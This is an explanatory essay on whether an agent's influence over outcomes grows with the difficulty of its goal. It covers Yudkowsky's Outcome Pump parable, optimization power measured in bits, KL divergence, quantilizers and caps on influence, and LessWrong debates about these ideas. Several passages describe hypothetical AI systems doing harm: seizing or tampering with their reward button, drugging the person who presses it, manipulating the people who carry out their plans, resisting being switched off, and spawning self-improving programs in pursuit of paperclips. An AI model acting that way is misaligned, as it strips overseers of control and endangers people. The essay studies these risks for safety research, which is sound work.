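# Bounded and unbounded influence over outcomes: should an agent's power to shape chance grow with the difficulty of its goal?

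## How an agent can change the chances of an outcome

An agent is anything that acts in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Its actions make some outcomes more likely than they would have been without it, and others less likely. A gardener who waters tomatoes, for example, raises the chance of a crop. People disagree about whether this influence has a limit. Perhaps an agent can multiply the chance of an outcome only by up to some fixed factor, or perhaps a capable enough agent can raise it as much as the goal requires, however difficult the goal is. The answer matters because an agent that can bring about very improbable outcomes may do so in ways that nobody who set the goal had in mind. Writers on decision theory and artificial intelligence have argued over this since the late 2000s, and much of the argument goes back to an imaginary machine called the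 Outcome Pump.

### The Outcome Pump

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on the risks of advanced AI. It describes the Outcome Pump, a mindless device containing a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. In the example, the user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and their elderly mother is inside. The device doesn't take instructions in English, so the user holds up a photograph of the mother, lets the scanners pick out her body, and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building.

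The gas main explodes, killing the mother and throwing her body far from the centre of the building. The device also has a Regret Button to protect the user from results they would hate, and it almost certainly resets any history in which the user presses the button. But a burning beam kills the user before they can reach it, and a history in which the user dies first still satisfies the setting. If the user tries again and forbids explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

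Yudkowsky draws a moral about values from the story: "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." In a 2024 note, he adds that the example isn't about an AI and was meant to show how much information it takes to specify what people want. He also observes in the story that a nuclear weapon would put even more distance between the mother and the building, and that a still more powerful device might fling her body out of the Solar System. So the result depends on both the wording of the wish and how much improbability the device can overcome.

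### Reset probabilities and conditioning

To measure how much an agent has changed the chances of an outcome, we compare them with the baseline distribution, which is the set of probabilities that outcomes would have if the agent exerted no influence. For a fair coin, the baseline distribution gives heads and tails a probability of one half each.

The Outcome Pump works on the baseline through reset probabilities. A reset probability is the chance that the device undoes a given outcome and runs events again. In Yudkowsky's example the user sets it at 99% for heads and 1% for tails. Take a thousand runs. About 500 come up heads, and the device lets 5 of those stand. About 500 come up tails, and it lets 495 stand. The remaining 500 runs go back to the start, where the same thing happens to them in the same proportions. Among the histories that stand, tails therefore outnumbers heads by 495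 to 5, which is 99 to 1. (In the story, any future that contains a reset is inconsistent and never happens, so nobody lives through the discarded flips. The arithmetic comes out the same.)

In general, if P(x) is the baseline probability of an outcome x and r(x) is its reset probability, the device gives x a new probability Q(x) in proportion to P(x) × (1 − r(x)). The factor 1 − r(x) is the chance that x stands once it occurs, and only the ratios between these chances affect Q(x). Yudkowsky imagines a machine that spits out money, with a reset probability of 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100. The $100 outcome is ten times as likely to stand, although the two reset probabilities are nearly identical. The user can therefore aim for as much money as possible without knowing the machine's maximum payout.

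By the same arithmetic, moderate settings have moderate effects. The coin's settings multiply the odds of tails by 99. The same settings would raise a one-in-a-billion chance to roughly one in ten million, and the user would probably conclude that the device didn't work. Reaching improbable goals reliably takes a larger multiplier, and at the extreme the device resets every miss.

That extreme is conditioning, which means discarding every outcome that misses the goal and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one. If the goal had a baseline chance of p, each remaining outcome becomes 1/p times as likely as before.

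Conditioning on a goal being achieved preserves the relative probabilities of the routes to it, where a route is any particular way the goal can come about. Suppose, with invented figures, that the mother has a 10% chance of ending up outside in the next few minutes. There is a 6% chance that a neighbour carries her out, a 3% chance that she falls from a window, and a 1% chance that an explosion throws her clear. Conditioning on her being outside multiplies each figure by ten, to 60%, 30% and 10%. The explosion becomes ten times as likely as before, but the neighbour is still six times as likely as the explosion.

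The user in the story instead tied the reset probability to distance, which favoured whichever routes carried the mother furthest. If an explosion avoids a reset a hundred times as often as a neighbour's rescue that ends on the pavement, the odds of explosion to neighbour go from 1:6 to 100:6. Some of the horror in the story therefore comes from the demand for more and more distance, and a plain request that she be outside would not have caused it.

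### Measuring influence in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposed a number for how much influence an agent has exerted. Rank all the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and find the one that came about. Then add up the baseline probability of that outcome and of everything the agent likes at least as much. The optimization power is the improbability of doing that well, in bits:

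optimization power = log₂ (1 / baseline probability of a result at least as good)

Each additional bit halves the baseline chance of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. An agent that lands on the second best of eight equally likely outcomes has exerted two bits, because two outcomes in eight, or one in four, would have been as good or better. A result with a baseline chance of one in ten is worth 3.3 bits. A one-in-a-million result is worth log₂(1,000,000), or 19.9 bits, which Yudkowsky rounds to 20. A one-in-a-billion result, about as improbable as thirty heads in a row, is worth 29.9. Because the scale is logarithmic, improvements count by ratio. As *A universal score for optimizers* (2018) points out for a very similar score, moving from the top 1% of outcomes to the top 0.1% is as "hard" as moving from the top 10% to the top 1%.

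In a follow-up a month later, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky also interprets the number as how surprised an observer would be by the result if they believed that no optimizing process was at work. A very surprising result is then evidence of such a process.

Any such measurement depends on the baseline, which isn't always easy to find. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. The same taco might therefore count for hardly any bits or a great many, depending on where the agent is. One can adjust the baseline to the surroundings, but that requires working out how likely tacos are in deserts, which the commenter suspects is nearly the whole problem.

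Measurements can also depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *A universal score for optimizers* gives the example of an agent that picks a number from 1 to 10, where higher is better. An agent that picks 8 earns 1.7 bits, since three of the ten choices do at least as well. If the agent plays twice and picks 8 both times, only 15 of the 100 possible pairs total at least 16, and the score rises to 2.7 bits. The score keeps rising as the agent repeats this choice, although the agent has found nothing new. Any limit stated as a multiple of the baseline, or as a number of bits, will have the same difficulties.

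### What the measure leaves out

Yudkowsky wanted to base a definition of intelligence on optimization power, and most of the early objections were to that use of it. The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power*, said it was not yet clear how the idea differed from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. A later commenter gave the example of a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. Without becoming any smarter, the idiot can now bring about far more improbable things than Einstein could.

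Yudkowsky accepted the distinction. Replying to another critic under the *Optimization* post, he said that cutting off a person's limbs makes them less powerful, but if they can still shape the world as they wish, they must be very intelligent. On this account, intelligence is optimization power divided by the resources the agent used. Hanson thought the division made little sense and proposed asking instead how output changes as each input changes, a relationship economists call a production function. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky conceded that dividing by resources was "a very naive method". If one mind gets 40 bits of optimization from a trillion calculations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, the ratios are the same, but the second mind may well be much better designed.

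Other critics objected that the measure ignores effort. Tim Tyler remarked that if one leaves out time, resources and the number of attempts, the "best" method is usually exhaustive search. A program that tries every possibility is sure to find the best one, and it gets full marks however long the search takes. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, objected that the size of a target is a poor guide to how hard it is to find. A tiny target in a huge space is easy to find if each small step towards it improves the result, but a much larger one can be practically impossible to find if small improvements lead away from it.

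A commenter named Toby compared two tasks for a program. The first is to output ten million binary digits in which no two neighbours differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so the measured power is 9,999,999 bits. The second is to output ten million digits that play as a pleasant song. Vastly more strings qualify, so the measured power is lower, although almost anyone would find the song harder to write. Yudkowsky answered that repeating a digit looks easy only to someone who already sees the short program that does it. A searcher who guessed at random, and learned from each guess only whether it had passed, would find the song first.

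That reply seems right about what the number measures, but it means the number doesn't measure work. This is a serious problem for a definition of intelligence. The objection about wealth mostly doesn't matter for limits on influence, because if a rich but unintelligent person can have a building blown up, it hardly matters that they did it with money rather than intelligence. The objection about effort still applies, because a limit of 20 bits doesn't specify how much time, money or ingenuity an agent may use.

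Optimization power also doesn't measure how much damage the agent may do along the way. Another commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not come up heads on its next flip. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a shell of machinery around the Sun to power an endless search for evidence that it was tricked. All this counts as slightly less than one bit of optimization power, because the coin already had about an even chance of not landing heads. The score depends only on how improbable it was that the goal would be met, however improbable the agent's way of meeting it.

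### A repair, and KL divergence

Another weakness of the 2008 measure is that it uses only the order of the agent's preferences, not their strength. *Optimisation Measures* (mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) gives an example with three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4 to the agent. One action guarantees the middle outcome, worth 3. Another gives an even chance of the worst or the best outcome, for an average value of 2. The safe action scores 0.58 bits and the gamble scores 0.79 on average, so the measure ranks the worse action higher.

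They then listed six conditions that a better measure should satisfy. For example, it should be zero when an action leaves the average value unchanged, it should rise whenever the average value rises, and the score of a gamble between two actions should be the average of their scores. They proved that only a rescaled version of the average value meets all six conditions. Such a measure would add nothing new, so they had to drop one of the conditions.

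Scott Garrabrant, a researcher who works on the theory of agents, suggested a solution that drops the condition on gambles. It starts with some measure of how much an action disturbs the world, regardless of anyone's goals. The amount of optimization is then the smallest disturbance that would have been enough to get a result at least as good, on average, as the agent's. An agent that causes a large disturbance doesn't score higher if a small one would have done as well. This fixes the problem with strength of preference, but not the problems with wealth and effort. The AI with the coin still gets a low score, because a small disturbance would have been enough there too.

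For the measure of disturbance they used KL divergence (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who introduced it in 1951), and so do many proposals for holding agents in check. KL divergence is an average measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. With P as the baseline distribution and Q as the distribution once the agent has acted, the definition is:

D(Q‖P) = the sum, over all outcomes x, of Q(x) × log₂ (Q(x) / P(x))

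The measure is a weighted average, over all outcomes, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the agent has made each one. The weights are the new probabilities. The result is in bits if the logarithms are base 2 and in nats if they are natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

In Yudkowsky's coin example, the Outcome Pump raised the probability of tails from 50% to 99%, a factor of 1.98, which has a base-2 logarithm of 0.986. It lowered the probability of heads from 50% to 1%, a factor of 0.02, which has a logarithm of −5.64. The divergence is the average of these logarithms weighted by the new probabilities, 0.99 × 0.986 − 0.01 × 5.64, or about 0.92 bits. If the device had conditioned on tails, ruling out heads altogether, the divergence would have been exactly 1 bit.

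The result depends on the order of the two distributions. If the baseline supplies the weights, as in Garrabrant's proposal, the same change to the coin comes to 2.3 bits, and the figure for ruling out heads altogether is infinite. Most work on restraining agents puts the agent's distribution first, as in the definition above.

### Four possibilities

There are four main ideas about how an agent's influence might change as its goal becomes less probable. We can distinguish them with just two example goals, one with a baseline chance of one in ten and the other one in a billion.

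The simplest idea is that an agent has as much influence as its goal requires. Its effect is like conditioning on the goal being achieved. If an easy goal has a one-in-ten chance and a hard goal has a one-in-a-billion chance, the agent multiplies the first chance by ten and the second by a billion, making both goals certain. The Outcome Pump mostly behaves this way, since any proposition that the laws of physics allow "somehow happens".

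Alternatively, there may be a cap on the factor by which an agent can multiply the baseline probability of any event. Designers can build in such a cap. For example, a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best fraction q of actions drawn from a baseline distribution, has a cap of 1/q. A cap of 1,000 wouldn't restrict an agent pursuing the easy goal, which needs only a factor of ten, but it would limit how likely the agent could make the hard goal.

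Influence may also have a point of failure. In Yudkowsky's account of the Outcome Pump, the time machine breaks down before the outcome occurs if the user asks for something too unlikely. Suppose that each run of events carries a one-in-a-million chance of a breakdown that permanently stops the resets. The device then stops at the goal or the breakdown, whichever comes first.

Finally, influence may carry a penalty that is larger for less probable outcomes. If the penalty is KL divergence, it is 3.3 bits for making the easy goal certain and 29.9 bits for making the hard one certain. What the agent does then depends on how much it values the goal, measured in the same units. Suppose the agent values success at ten bits and makes the best trade-off it can between value and penalty.

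| How influence behaves | Goal with a baseline chance of one in ten | Goal with a baseline chance of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Stretches to fit the goal | Certain | Certain |
| Cap of 1,000 | Certain | One in a million at most |
| Fails, with a one-in-a-million chance of breakdown on each run | Nearly certain; a breakdown comes first about once in 100,000 uses | About one in a thousand; otherwise a broken device |
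| Costs more as the outcome becomes less probable, with success worth ten bits | About 99% | About one in a million |

With these numbers, the cap and the cost have almost the same effect on the hard goal, but the cost no longer restrains an agent that values success enough. If success is worth forty bits instead of ten, the agent subject to the cost will raise the chance of the one-in-a-billion goal to about 99.9%, while the agent under the cap stays at one in a million however much success is worth.

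The values in the column for the easy goal hardly vary. Someone who watched an agent pursue only easy goals would see it succeed nearly every time, and would learn very little about whether it had a limit or what kind.

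## The view that influence grows to fit the goal

Few people think an agent could bring about anything at all. In *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty*, a 2021 dialogue with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky said that even a superintelligent AI would be far weaker than a time machine. A time machine can in effect buy the winning ticket in a fair lottery, whereas a superintelligence would have to rig the draw. But on his view, a capable agent would reach its limits only long after it had become able to achieve its goal in ways that would horrify the person who set it.

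### From a wish to a disaster

Yudkowsky's argument in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* starts from the fact that a wish names an endpoint. "Get my mother out of the building" specifies where she should end up but not how she gets there. The wish sounds much safer than it is because the person making it imagines only a few of the many routes to that endpoint. Without noticing, people leave out the plans they would find abhorrent. If you asked a passer-by to rescue your mother, they might pretend not to hear, but it wouldn't occur to them to blow up the building.

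Greater power then gives the device more ways to reach its goal. A fall from a second-storey window takes hardly any power, since people trapped in fires do sometimes fall. A gas explosion takes an unlucky coincidence. A nuclear explosion takes a much less likely one, and a commenter imagined a military transport plane failing nearby and the bomb on board going off on impact. Flinging her out of the Solar System would take something that no fire has ever caused. Each of these events puts her further from the building than the last, so a device that favours distance will choose later ones as it becomes more powerful. Greater intelligence has a similar effect. Yudkowsky expects a very intelligent agent to find something that no human would think of, just as no chimpanzee would think of a nuclear weapon.

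He concludes that there are only three kinds of genie: those that can safely be told to do whatever the wisher ought to wish for, those for which no wish is safe, including the Outcome Pump, and those that aren't very powerful or intelligent.

### Forbidding one route at a time

Forbidding bad routes one at a time leaves others open. In the story, a ban on explosions leads to the fall from the window. One could forbid falls as well, but Yudkowsky parodies the carefully drafted wish that would result, which rules out exploding the building, crumbling the walls so that the building no longer has boundaries, and waiting for the fire to burn out so that a rescue worker can bring out the body. Even a wish that she come out unhurt leaves much unspecified. She might be traumatised because a giant purple monster carried her out, or a wormhole might drop her on a desert island. The rescue might also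 kill the family dog or a stranger, and most people would accept only the dog's death.

Prohibitions fail in this way because they remove a route but leave the goal in place. If an agent always takes the highest-scoring route, forbidding that route makes it take the next highest, which is often similar. If the agent's effect is more like conditioning, the forbidden route's probability is redistributed among the other routes. In the invented figures from earlier, forbidding the explosion raises the chance of the neighbour's rescue from 60% to 67%, but also that of the fall from 30% to 33%.

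The number of prohibitions also becomes unmanageable. Suppose that outcomes differ in only 30 yes-or-no respects that the user cares about, such as whether the mother is alive and whether the dog is. That gives over a billion combinations, and a list of prohibitions has to deal with the bad ones case by case. Yudkowsky compares this to teaching a computer arithmetic by entering one sum at a time. People instead judge each case by their values, which take a lot of space to describe, but far less than a list of all the verdicts would. The list of prohibitions is finite, but it is complete only when it captures everything the user values, and nobody will get there by adding prohibitions one at a time.

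In the dialogue with Ngo, Yudkowsky made a related argument about rules of conduct. The world is complicated, so even a simple goal can require complicated behaviour. A manager who doesn't trust a bureaucrat to pursue a goal can work out what the goal requires and write it down as regulations, but a rule book that achieved the goal would need an unmanageable number of rules of the form "if you observe this, do that". Jaan Tallinn, a funder of AI safety research who commented on the exchange, defended rules because people who follow them are easier to predict and therefore to trust, which he thought was worth some loss of competence. That seems right, but it still means that rules make an agent less effective, and people who want a powerful agent usually want it for something difficult.

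### Danger in the plan

The Outcome Pump acts on the world directly, and that may be the trouble with it. Ngo suggested instead a system that only writes plans for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked why that would be any safer. If an AI designs microscopic machines, it makes no obvious difference whether the AI sends the DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or a person reads them and types them into an email. He said the work one was trying to do mattered, not the way one did it.

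He had come to this view partly through an unpublished story he wrote in 2002 and 2003. In the story, a time traveller's journey has to be consistent with itself, so everything that happens leads back to the conditions that started it. The people who built the time machine die, though no one intends it, because if they had lived they would have closed the loop. Their survival is incompatible with the endpoint, much as the user of the Outcome Pump has to die before reaching the Regret Button.

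Ngo then proposed a planner that considers only hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky agreed that this made sense and might be noticeably less dangerous. But he argued that if somebody described the real world to the planner as its next hypothetical, it would become the dangerous system without any internal change. A plan that would harm its readers in a hypothetical situation might also harm them in the real one.

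Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague and the dialogue's moderator, framed the argument in terms of the plan itself, using the example of a plan to get rich by founding a company. Most such plans fail. One that succeeded nearly every time, whatever the circumstances, would have to include ways of dealing with whatever went wrong. It might explain how to analyse competitors' psychology and put pressure on their weak points, which would be alarming no matter who or what had written it. Soares compared such a plan to a laser that refocuses when it meets fog. Its owner wants it to stay on target despite every obstacle except the owner's own attempt to switch it off. That exception is hard to build in, because being switched off also keeps the laser from reaching its target and so is one more thing to correct for.

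*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), an essay by Veedrac, takes the idea further with a story about a language model that has no goals or memory of its own. Its user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it recommends buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program, only because that is a good answer to the question. The program would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each one, and run all the code. The user decides not to run the program. If they had, it might have crashed, placed a dozen orders, or grown into a mass of programs improving one another in pursuit of paperclips.

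Prohibitions fail here too. When the user forbids the model from calling itself, it suggests calling another model instead. When the user asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory, the advice leads to self-replicating machines that could kill everyone if somebody sent them the wrong instructions. Veedrac argues that being very good at general tasks puts dangerous things within reach, and that an agent "merely actualizes this danger".

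One commenter on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* complained that it presented an intuition as an argument, and said that agency and optimization power clearly aren't independent on any reasonable definition. Veedrac's story partly supports the commenter, since nothing happens until somebody runs the program, and Veedrac grants that holding back is easier when no agent is involved. Still, the argument does establish that a plan isn't safe to follow just because its author had no ambitions.

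People can also read a plan before they follow it. Jiro, a commenter on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, proposed asking the genie to describe its plan and correcting it if the description mentioned an explosion. Others replied that a superintelligence might use strategies that nobody could understand. Jiro answered that one needs to understand only the result, and that a genie which hid the result would be malicious rather than clueless. This works for the burning building, where the result is obvious once someone mentions it, but less well for a plan that changes a whole society, because its results may be too subtle and too many to ask about them all.

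Not every strong plan is dangerous. A chess program finds strategies that no human can beat, but it can only use them to move pieces. Yudkowsky thought that if the world needed only a computer-checked proof of one theorem slightly beyond human reach, a system that had memorised many shallow patterns might plausibly supply it without killing anyone. So a plan is dangerous when it is strong and also has to deal with the wider world, including the people in it.

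Ngo disagreed with Yudkowsky at roughly this point. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021), he began by observing that AI had met several "grand challenges", including chess, with much less general systems than people had expected to need. In the dialogue he suggested that training might produce a planner that devotes 99% of its thinking to the problem and 1% to manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky thought that 1% would be lethal in a system able to design microscopic machines. Ngo thought Yudkowsky trusted one big abstraction too much, since humans plan effectively and still depart from it in many ways. Soares suspected that they really disagreed about how much people can achieve with plans that aren't like lasers. If such plans can achieve a great deal, people can get most of what they want without using the dangerous kind.

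### How much power the argument needs

Most of the steps in Yudkowsky's argument don't depend on great power. A wish specifies an endpoint, and the person making it overlooks some of the routes there, whether the agent is strong or weak. In Yudkowsky's example, some early biologists expected animals to evolve restraint in breeding if selection favoured groups with small populations. When experimenters selected for small populations in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, mainly of immature females. The biologists hadn't considered this outcome because they were looking for the solutions they would have chosen themselves, and ordinary selection was enough to produce it without anything like an Outcome Pump.

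The fall from the window needs very little power too. In the invented figures, the factor of ten that makes the mother's escape certain also gives the window a 30% chance. If a limit held the device to a factor of five, the chance of a fall would drop to 15%, but there would also be an even chance that she stayed in the fire. A limit on total influence can't remove the fall and keep the rescue when the two are about equally improbable to begin with. (Critics reply that ordinary rescues are much more common than disasters, so a modest wish would usually turn out well.)

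The nuclear explosion requires a lot of power, but only more than the user expected, not unlimited power. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had asked people to imagine time machines partly because they kept imagining superintelligences as stupid. If a person can see a way for an AI to get a certain number of paperclips, we should expect a superintelligence to get at least that many, because it won't overlook a strategy the person noticed. This reasoning fails for an agent that is better than people at some things and worse at others.

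Only the most sweeping conclusion, Yudkowsky's claim that no wish is safe unless it contains an entire human morality, depends on the agent having close to unlimited power. The more an agent can do, the more of its user's values it has to get right, so a less powerful agent could be safe with only some of them. For example, a device that can't open wormholes doesn't need to know how its user feels about being sent through one to a desert island.

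A defender of Yudkowsky's view can answer that an agent with modest influence won't be much use. When Ngo suggested ways of weakening an AI, such as restricting how far back its memory goes, Yudkowsky's usual response was to ask what anyone would then do with it. People turn to a powerful agent because their goal is hard, and a limit tight enough to rule out terrible ways of reaching the goal may rule out reaching it at all. Someone who wants the goal badly enough will raise the limit or use the agent to obtain a stronger agent. This seems to be the best argument for the view, and it applies to any limit that people are free to change.

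### Adopting the wisher's intention

In Yudkowsky's account, a genie that shares all of its user's standards of judgment would be safe without any limit on its power, and the user wouldn't have to make a wish. Some of his critics think that giving a genie those standards is easier than he suggests, and that limits on influence are therefore irrelevant.

One of them, a commenter named cubefox, pointed to language models trained to follow instructions, such as OpenAI's InstructGPT. These models mostly do what their users mean without sharing their users' morality, since some would also follow immoral instructions. A genie might therefore need to adopt only the intention behind a wish, which is much less than an entire morality.

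Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that he had always expected superintelligences to know what people want. The parable was about how much of that information must enter the preferences of a system with "unlimited or rather extremely large amounts of power" before it delivers what its user wants. He put the amount between a hundred and a billion bits, each the answer to a yes-or-no question, and used 13,333 as an example. The parable doesn't settle how hard it is to get those bits in, which might only require people to type 13,333 answers.

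That corrects a common misreading, but it doesn't fully answer cubefox, who had claimed that the models act on instructions as well as understanding them. Gwern, another commenter, gave a better reason for doubt. Every week for about a year, he asked ChatGPT for a poem that didn't rhyme, and it kept writing rhymes. In a separate conversation it could explain rhyming and pick out the rhymes in its own poem. Nobody at OpenAI had intended this. Gwern suspected that training on human ratings had taught the model to stick to the kinds of verse that scored reliably. During 2024 the success rate rose from zero to nearly half. The example is trivial, but it shows that a system can have the knowledge it needs to follow an instruction and still do something else.

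Matthew Barnett, a critic of these arguments, made the case with a hypothetical program that reliably scores how good any state of the world is. Human values would still be complicated, but an AI would only have to care about the program's output, which is simple to specify. Yudkowsky answered that the program must exist physically. If it takes the form of a person pressing a button, an AI that cares about the button may drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett thought people could keep control of the scoring, partly because judging an answer tends to be easier than producing one.

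The button is another endpoint that can be reached in many ways. A commenter had earlier suggested a similar safeguard for the Outcome Pump, in which it would reset everything unless the user, once satisfied, typed a long password. The same commenter noted that the device might instead rewire the user's brain so that they hated their mother, though this seemed much less likely than a proper rescue. An agent that had adopted the user's intention wouldn't do that, because it would care about what the approval was for. But the designers would then need a way to give the agent the intention itself rather than a sign of it.

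Another commenter asked whether even a genie with exactly the user's standards would be safe. People judge well among the kinds of options they have usually had. Tastiness was a good guide to which foods were healthy until manufacturers could choose from a far larger range of foods. A powerful genie would search a still larger range of options, and the outcomes that scored best by human standards might lack something valuable that had always accompanied high scores before. In that case, restricting the genie's options would help even if it wanted exactly what its user wanted.

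## The view that only improbable goals are dangerous

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* that the Outcome Pump, as Yudkowsky described it, would usually have saved the mother. People escape from burning buildings with someone's help far more often than buildings explode and hurl them out. A device that only reweights the baseline distribution should therefore produce a rescue, unless its settings strongly favour the explosion. Kwa thought Yudkowsky had missed this because the story predates quantilizers, which also draw from a baseline. In Kwa's view, a wish is unsafe only if the wished-for outcome was very unlikely to begin with.

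### Two wishes for the same rescue

Kwa described two ways of setting the device. In the first, the device has a 99.9% chance of resetting any history in which the mother is still within 100 metres of the building 20 minutes from now, and it never resets the others. The second shortens the time to five seconds and raises the chance to 99.9999%. He expected the first setting to save her, but thought the second might do something strange, such as blowing up the building.

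He gave no baseline probabilities, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose that over 20 minutes the mother has a 70% chance of staying inside, a 30% chance of rescue, and a one-in-a-million chance that an explosion throws her clear. The device keeps every history with a rescue or an explosion, but only one in a thousand of those in which she stays inside. That leaves weights of 0.3 for rescue, 0.0007 for staying inside and 0.000001 for an explosion. Dividing the rescue weight by the total gives a 99.8% chance of rescue.

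To get 100 metres away within five seconds, the mother would have to travel at 72 kilometres an hour, nearly twice the average speed of the fastest sprinters over that distance. Suppose the chance of a rescue that quick is one in a trillion, and the chance of an explosion moving her that far in time is one in a billion. The device resets all but one in a million misses, but the remaining misses still outnumber the successes by about a thousand to one, so she nearly always stays where she is. If the device instead reset every miss, she would certainly end up 100 metres away, and in 999 cases out of 1,000 an explosion would have put her there.

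| Wish and outcome | Baseline chance | With Kwa's reset probability | With unlimited resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes: stays inside | 70% | 0.2% | 0 |
| 20 minutes: rescue | 30% | 99.8% | Over 99.999% |
| 20 minutes: explosion | 1 in a million | 1 in 300,000 | 1 in 300,000 |
| 5 seconds: still too close | Nearly certain | 99.9% | 0 |
| 5 seconds: rescue | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million | 0.1% |
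| 5 seconds: explosion | 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 99.9% |

One formula covers both wishes. If the goal has a baseline chance of p, and the device resets misses with probability r and never resets a success, then every way of reaching the goal becomes more likely by the same factor:

factor = 1 / (p + (1 − p) × (1 − r))

This factor never exceeds 1/p, the factor for full conditioning, so a disaster with a baseline chance of d can't end up with a chance above d/p. If p is 30%, no disaster can become more than about 3.3 times as likely, but if p is one in a billion, a disaster can become up to a billion times as likely, which is hardly any protection. An easy goal therefore limits the device's influence even without a built-in limit.

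Not every improbable goal is dangerous. Thirty heads in a row is about as improbable as the five-second wish, but almost every route to it consists of a coin landing heads thirty times. A fairly likely goal can also be dangerous. Kwa allowed that if a rescue was extremely unlikely, the mother might jump and someone might carry her body away. Suppose that the stairs have collapsed, and that over 20 minutes the chance of a fatal jump followed by an ambulance is one in 100, while the chance of a rescue is one in 10,000. Even the cautious 99.9% setting then produces the fatal jump about 90% of the time and a rescue about 1% of the time, although the goal's baseline chance of about 1% wasn't especially remote. The wish was bad because nearly all the routes to it were bad, and a goal's improbability is only a rough guide to that.

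### How much the original wish favoured distance

The user in the story tied the reset probability to distance instead of choosing either of Kwa's settings, but the story gives no numbers for this. A commenter the others called Richard agreed with Kwa that the result would depend on exactly how the probability varied with distance, and thought some fairly simple version would make the device reasonably safe.

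With the baseline chances above, rescues outnumber explosions by 300,000 to one. Suppose a rescuer would carry the mother 30 metres and an explosion would throw her 90. If the user made an outcome's chance of standing proportional to distance, as it is to the payout in Yudkowsky's money machine, the explosion would be three times as likely to stand as the rescue, and rescues would still outnumber explosions by 100,000 to one. For the two to be equally common, the chance of standing would have to grow tenfold with roughly every 11 metres.

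Nothing in the story rules that out. The device accepts reset probabilities extremely close to 1, so it allows enormous ratios, and a frightened user with no sense of the scale might easily pick a large one. Even then, the demand for distance would be the cause, as in the earlier example.

### Whose probabilities count

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where this discussion took place, disagreed with Kwa. He pointed out that the story refers to the Open-Source Wish Project, whose members tried to word wishes so carefully that a malicious genie couldn't twist them. He took the story to be about wishes that something is trying to subvert. Richard replied that the Outcome Pump can't subvert anything, because it only reruns events until the right outcome occurs. Yudkowsky argued that this is just as bad as a malicious genie, and Richard thought that could be false. Habryka reread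 the story and accepted that it does specify how the device works.

Habryka's next objection was more serious. When the device resets time, something must happen differently on the next run. In a classical universe nothing would, because the present position and motion of every particle settle the future. So he thought the device must rely on quantum events, such as the decay of a radioactive atom, which can turn out differently from the same starting point. The baseline distribution would then be the physical distribution over quantum events, which wouldn't match the expectations of a person who knows how fires usually end.

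These two baselines can give very different results. Suppose the 30% chance of rescue only reflects the user's ignorance about whether a fire engine is already on its way. If one is coming, a rescue is practically certain. Otherwise, the quantum chance of a rescue in time is one in a trillion, and that of a suitable explosion is one in ten billion. The device can't summon an engine that never set out, because every reset returns to a world in which it didn't. With the 99.9% setting, the device would therefore do almost nothing, and the mother would get out only in the 30% of cases where help was already coming. With unlimited resets, it would blow up the building in 99% of the cases where no engine was coming, or about 69% of all cases.

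The formula still holds, since no outcome becomes more than 1/p times as likely. But p is now a physical probability that the user doesn't know. Someone could make a wish that seems to have a 30% chance of coming true when its physical probability is tiny. This seems to me the most important weakness in the claim that only improbable goals are dangerous, although a limit on the number of resets would protect the user here too.

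Kwa replied that he had been thinking of the quantum distribution, and he agreed that the user's own expectations were the wrong baseline. He thought his argument still held unless the building was practically certain to kill the mother from that moment on, or already contained hazardous materials with a significant chance of exploding. He also conceded that he might be overestimating how much quantum randomness can change in five minutes. If it can change very little, the device would have to condition very hard to get any result, and the building might then explode.

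One commenter proposed a version of the quantum device that replaces the time machine with a bomb, which destroys the whole region whenever the outcome doesn't occur. Anyone left afterwards is in a history in which it occurred. The same commenter couldn't see how to build a coherent device that worked on a person's expectations, since those probabilities exist only because the person lacks information.

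Another commenter thought that neither baseline fitted the story. Yudkowsky suggests that a powerful enough device might have aliens turn up in the neighbourhood at the right moment, but those aliens may have set out a thousand years ago, and new quantum events during the fire can't change whether they did. The device doesn't use the user's expectations either, because the user never considered the gas main. The commenter concluded that the Outcome Pump is magic and uses the probabilities the user ought to have, given what they have observed. On that reading, Kwa's argument works as it stands, because a sensible person who saw a burning building would expect rescues to be much more common than explosions.

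### Whether physics favours explosions

Habryka also guessed that, under the quantum baseline, the device would come close to moving particles by the smallest total distance that achieves the outcome. A slight rise in temperature in exactly the right place might set off a chain reaction and blow up the building. Getting the fire department to arrive five minutes earlier would require changing large-scale events, which he thought was much less likely.

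Others replied that the smallest disturbance might make firefighters decide to come earlier, make the mother decide to jump, or corrupt the device's sensors, rather than cause a gas explosion. A neuron is tiny compared with the hole in a gas pipe that an explosive leak would require, and the gas would also have to collect where it would throw the mother outwards. Habryka doubted that brains were so easy to influence. He expected them to be highly redundant, so that changing a decision would mean moving a lot of matter. The commenter who proposed the bomb thought firefighters' brains might be comparatively easy to steer, but pointed out that this helps only if firefighters are close enough to arrive in time.

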